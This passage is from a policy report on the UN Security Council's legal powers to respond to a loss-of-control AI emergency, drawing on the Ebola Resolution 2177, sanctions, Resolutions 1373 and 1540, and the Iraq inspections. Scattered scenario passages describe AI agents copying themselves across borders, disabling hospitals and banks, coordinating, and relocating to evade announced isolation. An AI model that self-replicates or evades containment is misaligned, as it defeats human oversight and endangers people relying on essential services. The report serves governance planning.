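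Governments also have reason to be careful with predictions. In a November 2002 resolution, the Council recognised a threat from Iraq's proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. This did not make the resolution unlawful, but it left many governments wary of threats they know about mainly from one country's intelligence. In an AI emergency, most of their information might come from one company.

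The Council has called many civil wars threats to the peace, so an AI system that is still inside one country is not automatically excluded. But the peace in question is international, and the United Nations' summary of Council practice refers to internal conflicts "with a regional or sub-regional dimension", such as fighting that sends refugees or weapons across a border. An AI system would need a comparable link across borders. An ordinary internet connection might provide one, because agents that can copy themselves could reach computers abroad far faster than refugees could reach a border. The link is much harder to show if engineers have cut the affected machines off from every outside network.

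A last objection, that a private company rather than a government lost control, does not rule out a finding under Article 39. The Council has dealt with private groups before, including UNITA in Angola and Boko Haram. Those groups took up arms deliberately, whereas the company in the running case had an accident and wants help, but Article 39 does not concern fault, so an accident at a blameless company could still threaten the peace. As the ICTY judges pointed out, the Council is not a judicial organ, and a finding that a situation threatens the peace does not convict anyone of causing it.

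Excluding private accidents would also leave out most AI development. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked in 2022. Governments can have incidents too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) counts among recent incidents both the Hugging Face break-in and a security incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded in July 2026, though it defines loss of control more loosely than this report does.

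### Three versions of the running case

The hardest case to bring under Article 39 is one in which every computer running the agents is in the United States and only American hospitals and banks are in trouble. A determination would be difficult to justify if the affected networks were cut off from the rest of the world, because the Council would be dealing with a grave domestic accident. If the networks were still connected, the Council could reasonably find that the risk of the agents spreading threatens international peace, much as it has with civil wars that might draw in a neighbour.

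The legal position changes if the only affected country is not the company's own. If the same agents disrupted hospitals only in a small state with few specialists, its government could blame the United States for failing to supervise the company, which would create a dispute between two countries. The government could also ask the Council for help, and it could then hardly object to interference in its domestic affairs.

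In the running case as first described, the agents are operating in several countries, including China, and no government can stop them alone. The Council could lawfully determine that this is a threat to the peace on either of two grounds, or both. The first is the harm itself, which crosses borders and disrupts essential services. The second is the risk that the harm leads to conflict between states. Chinese officials who find American software disabling their hospitals may not believe it is an accident, and they could retaliate. A misunderstanding between two nuclear-armed states is the kind of danger the Charter's drafters had in mind, so the Council would not need a new theory of what AI is.

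Suppose that nobody has been harmed yet, but the company reports that its agents have copied themselves onto computers in a dozen countries and that, in its own tests, they could shut down hospital networks. If independent experts confirm this, the Council may lawfully act, because the agents have already escaped and only the damage is a prediction. If the warning is instead that a model still on the company's own servers may escape, no uncontrolled AI system exists yet, and the Council would have to rely on a generic threat, as it did with proliferation. It probably has the power to do so, given how rarely anyone could challenge it, but it would be going further than it has before.

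### What the Council is likely to determine

The law therefore allows the Council to find a threat to the peace in most of these situations, but never requires it to. Members can agree that a situation is terrible and still decline to call it a threat to the peace because they fear what the label will lead to, dislike the precedent, or want to protect an ally.

Some governments doubt that the Council should deal with AI at all. Four Council members issued a carefully worded joint statement in December 2025, and the Stimson Center attributes that wording to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. A determination about one emergency would not be governance in that sense, and its sponsors would no doubt say so. Opponents could reply that once the Council had found one AI system to be a threat, it would be easier to make the same finding again.

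The Council is most likely to find a threat to the peace in the cross-border version. Wilson observes that distant states see their own interests in a crisis more easily when its effects spread beyond its source, and here many Council members would be worried about their own patients and banks. The resolution would probably be narrow. Members might base the finding on the extent of the disruption, describe the agents as its cause in neutral terms, and avoid general statements about AI or criticism of the company's home state.

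If a breach were confined to one country, the wishes of that country's government would probably matter most. The United States, for example, would have little reason to invite the Council in and could veto any determination it opposed. The Council would be more likely to act if a smaller state asked for help, though other members might help directly and see no need for a resolution. The Council could also investigate under Chapter VI, which requires no Article 39 determination.

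The Security Council is least likely to determine that a threat to the peace exists on the basis of a warning alone. Chesterman wrote in 2025 that AI did not then pose a threat comparable to nuclear weapons, and that there was no comparably visceral evidence of the harm it could do. In the 2026 incidents, AI agents broke into real systems, but nothing emerged like the images from Hiroshima and Nagasaki that motivated the early efforts to control atomic energy.

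The Council's recent record on prevention supports the same conclusion. In 2024 Switzerland and other members encouraged it to consider scientific developments more systematically, before they became threats. According to Security Council Report, attempts at practical follow-up, including analytical reports from the Secretary-General, did not succeed. Members who could not agree to commission reports on new technology would need very strong evidence to declare an AI system a threat to the peace before it had caused serious harm.

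## What did the 2014 Ebola resolution do, and how far does it serve as a precedent?

On 18 September 2014, in Resolution 2177, the Council declared a disease outbreak a threat to international peace and security for the first time. The resolution is the closest precedent for the running case because no government or armed group had caused the outbreak, so the Council had nobody to negotiate with or punish.

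### How an epidemic reached the Council

Ebola is a virus that causes a severe and often fatal fever. The West African outbreak began in Guinea in late 2013 and soon spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone after Guinea's health ministry reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, on 23 March 2014. On 20 June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the outbreak "totally out of control". The Security Council first responded on 9 July, with a few lines in a press statement that also covered other West African matters.

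On 8 August WHO declared a "public health emergency of international concern". *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* (Burci and Quirin, 2014) explains that this declaration allows WHO's director-general to issue temporary recommendations under the International Health Regulations, the agreed rules on the international spread of disease. The recommendations do not bind states, but a state that goes beyond them has to justify doing so. WHO recommended that governments avoid general border closures and bans on commercial flights, but many governments ignored the advice.

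The Council paid closer attention once the epidemic began to threaten UNMIL, the peacekeeping mission it had kept in Liberia since a long civil war ended in 2003. On 16 August protesters overran an isolation centre in the capital, Monrovia, and 17 patients escaped. The government then quarantined West Point, a slum of about 70,000 people, and a boy died in the clashes that followed. Some countries that supplied UNMIL's soldiers spoke of withdrawing them. On 15 September the Council extended the mission for three months and halted its planned reduction.

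The outbreak was also growing quickly. By 16 September WHO had counted 4,985 cases and 2,461 deaths, and half of the cases came from the previous three weeks. Security Council Report's *Security Council Meeting and Resolution on Ebola Crisis* (2014) gives these figures and describes how members negotiated the resolution. The United States, which held the presidency that month, circulated a draft late on 15 September. Members held one round of talks, and American and Russian diplomats then settled their differences separately. By the afternoon of 17 September the draft was "under silence", meaning that it would go forward unless a member objected.

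Russia was uneasy about calling the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. The United States kept the phrase but applied it only to the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak "in Africa". This seems to have been enough for Russia, and all 15 members voted for the resolution the next day.

Any UN member may co-sponsor a draft, which means putting its name to the text, even if it has no vote on the Council. The official draft, as the UN Security Council (2014) published it, names 134 co-sponsors, including all five permanent members. This was a record at the time. (Some accounts say 130, the figure that the US ambassador, Samantha Power, gave at the meeting.)

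Not all the governments that supported the resolution agreed with its central claim. Colombia co-sponsored it and then told the Council that Ebola could weaken some of the affected countries but did not threaten international peace as a whole, as Wilson records. Argentina, a Council member, co-sponsored and voted for the resolution but still argued that the causes and consequences of the epidemic were a matter for the General Assembly, WHO and other bodies. Governments with such doubts might have been less willing to support the resolution if it had required anything of them.

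### What the resolution says

A Security Council resolution has a preamble, which gives the Council's reasons, and numbered operative paragraphs, which set out what should happen. In Resolution 2177, the finding of a threat is in the preamble. The finding begins with the word "Determining", which echoes Article 39, but the resolution does not cite that article or state that the Council is acting under Chapter VII.

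The resolution's full text appears in the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). These are its main requests.

| Paragraph | Verb | Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Encourages" | Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone | Speed up diagnosis, isolation of suspected cases, treatment and public education |
| 4 | "Calls on" | UN members, airlines and shipping companies | Lift general travel and border restrictions; keep transport links open |
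| 7 | "Calls on" | UN members | Provide field hospitals, staff, laboratories and airlift |
| 9 | "Urges" | UN members | Carry out WHO's temporary recommendations |
| 11 | "Requests" | The Secretary-General | Help to ensure that UN agencies speed up their response |
| 12 | "Encourages" | WHO | Strengthen its technical leadership and support to governments |
| 13 | "Decides" | The Council itself | "Remain seized of the matter" |

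The resolution uses the verb "decides" only once, in the standard closing line that keeps the subject on the Council's agenda. None of its requests to governments is legally binding. Paragraph 9, for example, only "urges" them to follow WHO's advice. The drafters could have made that advice a legal duty by writing "decides that Member States shall" instead and stating that the Council was acting under Chapter VII.

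### What lawyers make of the gap

Lawyers have disagreed about how to classify the resolution, which found a threat to the peace but ordered nothing. On the day of the vote, Opinio Juris' *The UN Security Council Takes up Ebola* (2014) placed it under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and attributed this to Russian concerns. The day before, Security Council Report had written that the draft was not under Chapter VII.

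Others start from the determination, which Murphy (2020), in *COVID-19 and the UN Security Council*, treats as an Article 39 finding that activated the Council's most powerful tool. Frau (2016), in *Law as an Antidote?*, also considers Resolution 2177 a Chapter VII resolution, but one without effective legal remedies. Burci and Quirin are more cautious. They think the determination points to Chapter VII as the legal basis, but note that it appears only in the preamble and that the Council took no enforcement action.

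Another reading, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Infectious diseases as a new threat to international peace and security* (2016), is that the Council adopted no decision and only recommended provisional measures under Article 40. This is hard to reconcile with the Charter, because Article 40 concerns measures that the parties to a situation should comply with, and an epidemic has no parties.

The Chapter VI reading has a similar weakness, because that chapter covers disputes and situations "likely to endanger" peace, whereas "threat to the peace" is the language of Article 39. The simplest explanation is that the Council made an Article 39 determination and then chose to recommend, the milder of the article's two options. On this view, the resolution belongs to Chapter VII in substance, and the drafters didn't name the chapter because some members disliked what that implied.

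The label makes little difference to what states had to do. Under the test from the Namibia opinion, the resolution's wording, the negotiations and the lack of any reference to Chapter VII all suggest that the Council did not mean to bind anyone. None of these writers identifies a duty that the resolution imposed on a state.

Diallo (2018), in *The Ebola Pandemic as a Threat to International Peace and Security*, thinks the Council could have gone further by making binding decisions, rather than recommendations, on specific points such as health protocols or the lifting of travel restrictions. Because such an order would have covered one outbreak in one region, governments would have found it harder to accuse the Council of legislating for the world.

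### Who created the UN's Ebola mission

Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon decided to set up the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER) and informed the Security Council and the General Assembly in letters dated 17 September 2014. He announced the mission at the Council's meeting the next day, before the vote on the resolution. The resolution's text does not mention UNMEER, although people often credit the resolution with creating it. On 19 September the General Assembly adopted Resolution 69/1, which asked Ban to take the measures needed to carry out his plan promptly.

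Ban called UNMEER an "emergency health mission", the first in the UN's history, and ran it under his own authority. It was neither a peacekeeping operation nor a political mission. It had its headquarters in Accra, Ghana, and about a hundred UN staff, according to Diallo. Its main job was to coordinate the agencies, governments and charities already working in the three countries.

The results were mixed. The mission started slowly because the UN had never run one of this kind and had to build it during the crisis. In Sierra Leone, Britain at first preferred to work directly with parts of the government and with charities, although it had co-sponsored the Council's resolution. Cooperation improved in 2015.

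For an AI emergency, how the UN created UNMEER may be a more useful precedent than what UNMEER achieved. The Secretary-General and the Assembly set it up within three days without using any of the Council's powers, and no permanent member could have vetoed the Assembly's vote. But UNMEER worked in countries that wanted it there, and neither the Secretary-General nor the Assembly could have sent it into a country that refused.

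### Borders, money and deployments

The Council's clearest request in the resolution was that governments stop isolating the three countries. In a letter of 29 August, their presidents had called the travel bans and cancelled flights "virtual economic sanctions and trade embargos". The restrictions also made it harder for doctors and supplies to get in.

Two months after the vote, Burci and Quirin still described compliance with WHO's advice as uneven, especially on borders and flights. Some governments added new restrictions. Lewis reported in *Ebola*, written after October 2014, that several countries had suspended visa applications from West African passport holders. Diallo names Australia and Canada, both co-sponsors of the resolution, among the countries that stopped considering applications from people in the affected states. Australia had also voted for the resolution as a Council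 member, and its ambassador had told the meeting that blanket travel restrictions were making it harder to fly in medical staff.

The Council's appeal probably still helped keep some commercial flights going by giving airlines and governments a reason to resist public pressure at home. The size of that effect is hard to judge because Royal Air Maroc and Turkish Airlines were already flying to the region when the Council met, and Ghana had already agreed to let UNMIL's flights from Monrovia resume.

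It is equally hard to separate the resolution's effect on funding and deployments from decisions governments had already made. Before the vote, the United States had announced 17 treatment centres with 1,700 beds and a command centre involving 3,000 military personnel. Britain had promised 700 beds in Sierra Leone, Cuba was sending 165 doctors and nurses, and the World Bank had announced a grant of $105 million. The largest commitments therefore came before the resolution, which partly reflected them.

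The meeting put pressure on other governments to contribute. The United States asked them to come with specific offers, and American officials telephoned governments to ask for pledges. Many governments made specific offers. Malaysia, for example, announced a shipment of 20.9 million medical gloves, and Norway tripled its contribution. The UN had estimated that the response needed almost $1 billion, and its Ebola coordinator, David Nabarro, thought the response had to become 20 times larger. Security Council Report judged that the main US aim in calling the meeting was to raise the profile of the crisis, and the meeting achieved that aim.

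The Council continued to follow the epidemic for a while. Security Council Report's *Briefing and Consultations on Ebola* (2014) describes a second meeting on 14 October, at which UNMEER's head, Anthony Banbury, was due to brief members. The epidemic ended in June 2016, after more than 28,600 reported cases and 11,300 deaths in the three countries.

### Between HIV/AIDS and Congo

Resolution 2177 looks less like the start of a trend when compared with the Council's other decisions on disease. The Council first debated a health issue as a security matter on 10 January 2000, when US Vice-President Al Gore chaired a meeting on AIDS in Africa. Russia and China did not speak. That July the Council adopted Resolution 1308, which recognised that HIV/AIDS, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security", but dealt mainly with AIDS training for UN peacekeepers.

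According to Security Council Report's *October 2014 Monthly Forecast* (2014), this narrower focus made the text easier to accept for members who did not want the Council to move into non-traditional security issues. A second resolution on AIDS, in 2011, was also mostly about conflict and peacekeeping. Neither resolution called AIDS a threat to international peace and security.

In 2018 Ebola broke out in North Kivu, an eastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where armed groups had been fighting for years. This time the main security problem was the violence around the outbreak. On 30 October the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2439, which condemned attacks by armed groups that were hindering the response and insisted on safe access for health workers.

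Villarreal's *The Security Council and COVID-19* distinguishes "diseases within security", where an outbreak happens during a conflict or other instability that already concerns the Council, from "securitized diseases", where the Council treats the outbreak itself as the threat. Resolution 1308 mostly belongs to the first group and Resolution 2177 to the second. Villarreal places the later Congo outbreak in the first group because a 2019 resolution combined the Ebola response with the work of the UN peacekeeping mission there. That resolution included a binding arms embargo under Chapter VII, but the embargo applied to armed groups.

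The same distinction would apply to AI. If an army's AI system malfunctioned during a war, the Council could deal with it as part of the war, as it dealt with Ebola in Congo. The running case involves no war, so the Council would have to treat the AI system itself as the threat. Resolution 2177 is the only one of the Council's resolutions on disease that clearly treats an outbreak itself as the threat, and the Council did not do so again for COVID-19 in 2020.

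### How the running case compares

Resolution 2177 supports an Article 39 determination in the running case in one important respect. According to an article on Völkerrechtsblog, the Council had never before treated an entirely natural event as a threat to the peace, and the legal discussion would have been different if somebody had spread the virus deliberately. If a threat needs no human cause, an accident with software that people built should qualify more easily, and a government could no longer argue that Article 39 requires an enemy.

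The Council named the extent of the Ebola outbreak as the threat, and did not make its finding conditional on any violence. A sceptic could still fairly object that the resolution was really about war. Liberia and Sierra Leone had emerged from civil wars about a decade earlier, and the preamble warns that the epidemic could reverse peacebuilding gains and lead to unrest. France, Rwanda and South Korea all made this argument at the meeting. An AI system that closed hospitals in rich and stable countries would not pose the same danger of renewed civil war. The sponsors of an AI resolution would therefore need to explain how the disruption might lead to conflict, for example if the United States or China mistakenly blamed the other for it.

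The affected states also gave their consent. The presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had asked for a UN resolution, and their foreign ministers came to New York to support it. In the running case, governments whose hospitals had closed would probably be just as willing to ask for help. But while foreign doctors treated Ebola patients in the countries that had requested them, engineers might have to shut down computers in a country that had not asked for help and was suffering little harm.

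The great powers had few reasons to object in 2014. The United States proposed the resolution, Russia had sent a specialist team to Guinea, and China was providing experts and supplies. None of the five permanent members had to close a business, open its records or admit a mistake. In the running case, the agents come from a US company and some of the computers are in China, so effective measures would affect both countries directly. The compromise that satisfied Russia in 2014 was to add the words "in Africa", which kept the finding away from the permanent members' own territory. No similar phrase could do that for an emergency that began in one permanent member and had spread to another.

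Council members also broadly accepted WHO's assessment of the outbreak. WHO had declared an emergency, published a response plan and counted the cases, and Médecins Sans Frontières had reached the same conclusions in the field. Diallo argues that the Council in effect adopted the experts' assessment instead of making its own, which answers the charge that it acted arbitrarily.

WHO was an imperfect source. Villarreal writes that its early statements deferred to the governments of Guinea and Sierra Leone, which were reluctant to raise the alarm. The Global Observatory adds that WHO's director-general has no formal way to recommend that the Council take up a matter, so Power had to suggest the meeting. Governments have not given any international body authority comparable to WHO's to declare an AI emergency and recommend what states should do. The UN's scientific panel can assess evidence,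 but there would be no official declaration to show a Council member who doubted that control had been lost.

The Ebola virus was deadly but fairly predictable. Cases were doubling about every three weeks, and health workers knew they could interrupt transmission by isolating patients, tracing their contacts and burying the dead safely. AI agents could be harder to plan against. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had exchanged messages and worked together, and a more capable system might change its methods as engineers closed off each route. Unlike a virus, it might also read a public resolution that listed the data centres due for isolation, and copy itself elsewhere before they were cut off.

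The biggest difference between the Ebola outbreak and an AI emergency is in the action needed. West Africa lacked beds, laboratories, protective clothing and trained staff, which governments could supply voluntarily. Even if half of them did nothing, contributions from the rest still saved lives. Containing an uncontrolled AI system may depend much more on every country cooperating, because AI agents could spread again from a single country that hadn't removed them.

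The Council would probably also give the opposite advice on isolation. In 2014 it asked states to keep flights, ports and borders open, because cutting the region off was making the epidemic worse. In the running case it would more likely ask them to disconnect networks and switch off computers, which would harm their own citizens and companies. The closest public health measure is compulsory quarantine. A UN panel of senior figures suggested in 2004 that the Council could work with WHO to enforce quarantine measures under Chapter VII. The Council did not try this in 2014, although the Ebola epidemic gave it an occasion to.

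There were good reasons for that restraint. Wilson points out that sanctions and military force are meant to change somebody's behaviour, and that nobody was responsible for Ebola. Burci and Quirin doubt that enforcement would have had much practical value. Both points are right about the virus, but they do not fully apply to the border closures. Identifiable governments had chosen to close their borders and could have reopened them, so an order to do so would have had a clear addressee and purpose.

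The published accounts of the negotiations do not mention anyone proposing such an order, so it is uncertain whether members would have refused to bind other states or never considered it. The Council only asked states to lift the closures, even though it had a unanimous vote, the consent of the affected countries and expert advice that the closures were doing harm. A government that wants the Council to order the shutdown of computers in an AI emergency can cite Resolution 2177 as a precedent for the finding of a threat, but not for the order itself.

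## What could the Council order, and who would carry it out?

Many people would have to act at about the same time to end the emergency in the running case. The company would have to stop running the model behind its agents and share what it knows about them. Owners of computers in China and elsewhere would have to disconnect their machines, and cloud providers, which rent out computing power, would have to close any accounts the agents were using. The Council can do none of this itself, but once it has made an Article 39 determination, it can use Articles 40 to 42 of the UN Charter to make governments ensure that it happens.

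### A temporary halt under Article 40

The Council has mostly used Article 40, on provisional measures, for ceasefires and troop withdrawals. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal compared such measures to a "holding operation". In the running case, the Council could require a halt to releases of the company's model. It could also require governments to isolate the affected machines, preserve their records and refrain from retaliating against one another while engineers look for the cause.

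Lawyers have disputed whether such measures bind anyone, because Article 40 says only that the Council may "call upon" the parties. Wood and Sthoeger think practice has settled the matter (*The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, 2022). In July 1948 the Council "ordered" a ceasefire in Palestine under Article 40 and gave the parties 24 hours to stop fighting in Jerusalem. It cited the article again when it demanded a ceasefire between Iran and Iraq in 1987 and Iraq's withdrawal from Kuwait in 1990, and Council members treated both demands as legal obligations.

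The most useful example for AI is Resolution 1696 of July 2006, because the Council used Article 40 to order a halt to a technical activity and made an expert body's request legally binding. It demanded that Iran suspend its uranium enrichment work, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had already asked Iran to do. Iran did not comply, and in December the Council imposed sanctions.

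Provisional measures could make a halt easier to accept because they do not prejudge anyone's claims. The US government could stop the company from running its model without admitting fault, and China could isolate machines without giving up a claim for compensation.

The halt would have to be temporary, however. Wood and Sthoeger think the Council should make an Article 39 determination before ordering it. They add that even if Article 40 measures were not binding, the Council could take the same steps under Article 41. Drafters short of time would therefore do well to cite both articles.

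### Connections, computing and money under Article 41

Article 41 covers any measure short of armed force, including the "complete or partial interruption" of trade and communications. The Council has used it to impose arms embargoes, asset freezes, travel bans and bans on trade in diamonds, timber and coal. In January 2022 it had 14 sets of sanctions in force. It has also used its powers short of force to create two criminal tribunals and to govern Kosovo and East Timor for a time. Under the same powers, it set up a commission that paid about $52.4 billion, funded by Iraqi oil sales, for losses from the invasion of Kuwait. None of these measures is among the examples listed in Article 41, so the absence of data centres from that list would not prevent the Council from acting on them.

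In the running case, the Council could use Article 41 to contain the agents. It could require states to make network operators block traffic to and from listed machines. If the agents were renting computing power, it could also require states to make cloud providers suspend the accounts and banks freeze the money. Article 41 allows "partial" interruption of communications, and cutting off a few thousand machines is a much smaller step than cutting off a country.

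A broad internet cut-off could hurt the people it was meant to protect. A hospital that loses its connection may be no better off than one whose computers the agents have disabled. The trade sanctions of the early 1990s severely harmed whole populations, and the Council has since moved to targeted measures. When it banned flights to and from Libya in 1992, it exempted flights it approved on humanitarian grounds. An order to disconnect networks would need a similar exemption for hospitals, emergency services and the engineers removing the agents.

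The Council more often uses Article 41 to put pressure on a government. If a state refused to disconnect its machines, the Council could ban the sale of advanced AI chips to it. The ban would not affect agents already running there, and this kind of pressure works slowly. The sanctions on Libya began in 1992, but Libya did not surrender the two Lockerbie suspects until 1999. By then the Organisation of African Unity had told the Council that its members would stop complying unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a third country, and both governments had accepted.

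Remote removal of the agents is the hardest measure to classify. The company's engineers might be able to delete them over the internet, but entering somebody else's computer without permission is a crime in many countries. The Council could require states to allow the removal. If a state refused, the Council could perhaps authorise others to go ahead, and Article 41 seems broad enough for an operation that involves no armed force. But if the operation might damage a power station or a hospital's equipment, governments could argue that it belonged under Article 42.

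### Force under Article 42, and the troops the UN never received

Article 42 allows military action, including blockades. According to the UN's account of Council practice, the UN has no armed forces of its own, so the Council authorises peacekeeping operations, multinational forces or regional organisations to act. In November 1990 the Council authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to end the Iraqi occupation. It used similar words in 2011 to authorise the protection of civilians in Libya.

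The Charter's drafters had planned a stronger system. In Article 43, all UN members promised to make armed forces available to the Council "on its call", under agreements they would negotiate as soon as possible. Members would also keep air force units ready for urgent action, and a Military Staff Committee of the permanent members' chiefs of staff would direct the forces. In the late 1940s the permanent members failed to agree on the size and make-up of these forces, and no state ever concluded such an agreement.

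The Military Staff Committee still meets regularly but has had little influence. US law still authorises the president to negotiate an Article 43 agreement, subject to approval by Congress. Until such agreements exist, no state has to send troops when the Council asks, so the UN must negotiate for them each time.

This gap probably matters less for AI than for wars. Bombing a data centre would destroy the copies of the agents there, along with the evidence of how they worked, and might kill the staff. Copies in other countries would keep running. A coalition would also be very unlikely to attack a data centre in the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. Force would be more plausible if an armed group controlled the site and soldiers had to protect the engineers or cut the power.

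### How an order reaches a company

Private companies own much of the world's digital infrastructure, as Security Council Report points out, so companies would ultimately have to carry out almost every measure in the running case. Since the Council would reach them through states, each government would need the power under its own law to pass the order on to them.

The main U.S. law for carrying out Council measures is section 5 of the United Nations Participation Act of 1945, codified as *Economic and communication sanctions pursuant to United Nations Security Council Resolution*. When the Council decides on measures under Article 41 and calls on the United States to apply them, the president may, despite any other law, "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" economic relations and communications between the United States and foreign countries or people. Anyone who wilfully breaks the president's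 rules faces a fine of up to $1 million, and individuals also face up to 20 years in prison.

For example, the Council imposed an arms embargo on Rwanda on 17 May 1994, during the genocide. Nine days later President Clinton signed an executive order under section 5 that prohibited anyone in the United States, and any American person or company abroad, from supplying arms to Rwanda. The order overrode existing contracts and licences, and made the State and Commerce departments responsible for writing and enforcing the detailed rules.

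Section 5 would only partly cover the running case. It applies to measures under Article 41, so an order based on Article 40 alone would not trigger it. It also concerns dealings across borders, so the president could probably use it to cut links between the company's servers and agents running in China. It is less clear that he could use it to shut down servers in the United States that communicated only with other American machines. The government might need another law for that.

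The law also provides only that the president "may" act, although the Charter obliges the United States to comply. Congress can also override the Council's sanctions in domestic law, as it did in 1971 when it let American companies import chromium from Southern Rhodesia. It did not restore the ban until 1977, when it amended section 5.

Courts can also obstruct a Council order. A Saudi businessman named Kadi challenged the EU regulation that froze his assets under the Council's al-Qaida sanctions, and in 2008 the European Union's highest court struck it down. The court relied on EU law and did not dispute that the Council's decision bound states under international law. After this and similar cases, the Council appointed an ombudsperson to review requests to be removed from the sanctions list. A cloud company told to disconnect its customers might bring a similar challenge, so a resolution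 should give owners a way to have a wrongly listed machine reconnected.

### Duties for every state: Resolutions 1373 and 1540

The drafter of an AI resolution would start from texts that governments have already accepted. One is Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, at a night meeting that lasted three minutes. It required all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets "without delay", deny terrorists safe haven and give other states early warning of attacks. The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001) contains the full text.

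The resolution also required states to prohibit their nationals, and anyone on their territory, from making money or financial services available to terrorists. A drafter could turn this into an AI measure by replacing money with computing power. Other paragraphs were optional. For example, the Council only called on states to exchange operational information faster, which would probably have to be compulsory in an AI emergency.

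Every UN member eventually reported to the committee the Council created to monitor the resolution, and many passed new laws on terrorist financing. But the resolution did not define terrorism, so each government decided for itself who counted as a terrorist, and some used the new laws against political opponents. A resolution that ordered states to act against "uncontrolled AI" without defining it could be abused in the same way.

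In April 2004, the Council took a similar approach to weapons of mass destruction. Its *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires every state to pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for sensitive materials, secure them and control their export. An AI version might require governments to make developers protect the files that contain their most capable models and keep track of who runs copies of them. This could help prevent a later emergency, but would do little during the first weeks of the running case, because legislatures usually need months to pass a law.

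Many states passed new laws and export controls after Resolution 1540, but compliance was slow. The Council asked for first reports within six months, and more than a decade later over a dozen states had still not sent one. Compliance with so broad a text is also hard to check. A 2016 report by the monitoring committee, cited by Wang (2025) in *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*, listed 64,076 possible measures. The Council originally set up the committee for no more than two years, but its current mandate runs until 2032.

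### The objection that the Council should not legislate

These two resolutions provoked a dispute that any general AI resolution would revive. According to *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Marschik, 2005), the Council's boldest measures before 2001, such as drawing borders and creating tribunals, all related to a conflict in a particular territory. Resolution 1373 instead created "general and abstract obligations" for every state. To critics this looked like legislation, which international law normally leaves to treaties that each state can join or refuse.

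The criticism grew with Resolution 1540. Representatives of more than 50 states spoke at a debate six days before the vote, and some wanted a less coercive text, RFE/RL (2004) reported. Pakistan, then an elected member, repeated the objection just after the vote. Its ambassador said that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004). The ambassador argued that a body of 15 states was not representative and could never enforce disarmament on the five members with both nuclear weapons and the veto.

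Much of this applies to AI. The leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China, which could vote for duties that nobody could enforce on them. Other governments could reasonably ask why they should bear the cost of regulating a technology they do not produce.

Supporters of Resolution 1540 replied that it filled a gap. Algeria, which had shared some of the concerns, said that the Council had to act "on an exceptional basis" because there were no binding international rules. Spain openly accepted that the Council was legislating for all states, and welcomed the consensus behind the text for that reason. The sponsors had revised the draft three times in response to criticism, and Pakistan voted for it.

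Wood and Sthoeger find nothing in the Charter that limits the Council to acting case by case. They observe that governments have often complained about the burdens of resolutions that go beyond a single case but have not challenged their legality. Wang denies that the Council has acquired a power to legislate, although he accepts that the existing resolutions are binding. He adds that the Council has largely avoided adopting more in the past decade.

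The objection is strong against a permanent AI code written by 15 governments, but much weaker against orders that concern one set of agents and expire after a few weeks. According to the UN Security Council's record, one critic argued during the 2004 debate that the "temporary and immediate nature" of the Council's work made it unsuited to lasting arrangements, but an emergency order would also be temporary and immediate.

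Governments can also refuse to comply if the Council goes too far. According to a text published by New York University's Institute for International Law and Justice (IILJ, 2017), there is no formal process for reviewing Council decisions, and the ultimate sanctions against it are political, including such refusals. The text's advice is that the Council keep its "extraordinary powers for extraordinary purposes".

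### Inspectors in Iraq

An order to disconnect machines is worth little if nobody can check compliance. The Council's longest experience of checking comes from Iraq. In Resolution 687, adopted in April 1991 after the Gulf War, it required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry out the inspections and gave the nuclear side to the IAEA. The embargo on Iraqi oil would end only when the disarmament was complete.

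UNSCOM's inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical warfare agents. But Iraq obstructed them from the start. In September 1991 Iraqi officials held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to hand back documents about the nuclear programme. Iraq also denied until 1995 that it had produced biological weapons. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for failing to cooperate, and did not return for almost four years.

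In Resolution 1441 of November 2002, the Council gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply and demanded "immediate, unimpeded, unconditional, and unrestricted access" for a successor body and the IAEA. This covered buildings, records and private interviews with Iraqi experts. Inspectors returned within three weeks. They made hundreds of visits and had Iraq destroy around 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but found no stockpiles of banned weapons. They withdrew in March 2003, shortly before the United States and its allies invaded.

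The inspection powers in Resolution 1441 would work fairly well for AI. Inspectors in the running case would need to enter data centres, read logs and question the company's engineers without a manager in the room. They could not easily prove that no copy of the agents remained anywhere. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 and could not show convincingly that they were gone. Software is far easier to hide than a missile, so if a resolution demanded proof of complete removal before anyone could reconnect, the disconnection might never end.

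Iraq also shows the danger of being vague about what follows non-compliance. Resolution 1441 warned of "serious consequences" without saying who would decide on them. The United States and Britain argued that Iraq's breaches had revived the 1990 authorisation of force, while France, Russia and others held that force required a new Council decision. Members remembered this in 2004, when Germany stressed that Resolution 1540 allowed no unilateral enforcement. An AI resolution should state clearly that any use of force would also need a new Council decision.

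### Syria, and the missing AI agency

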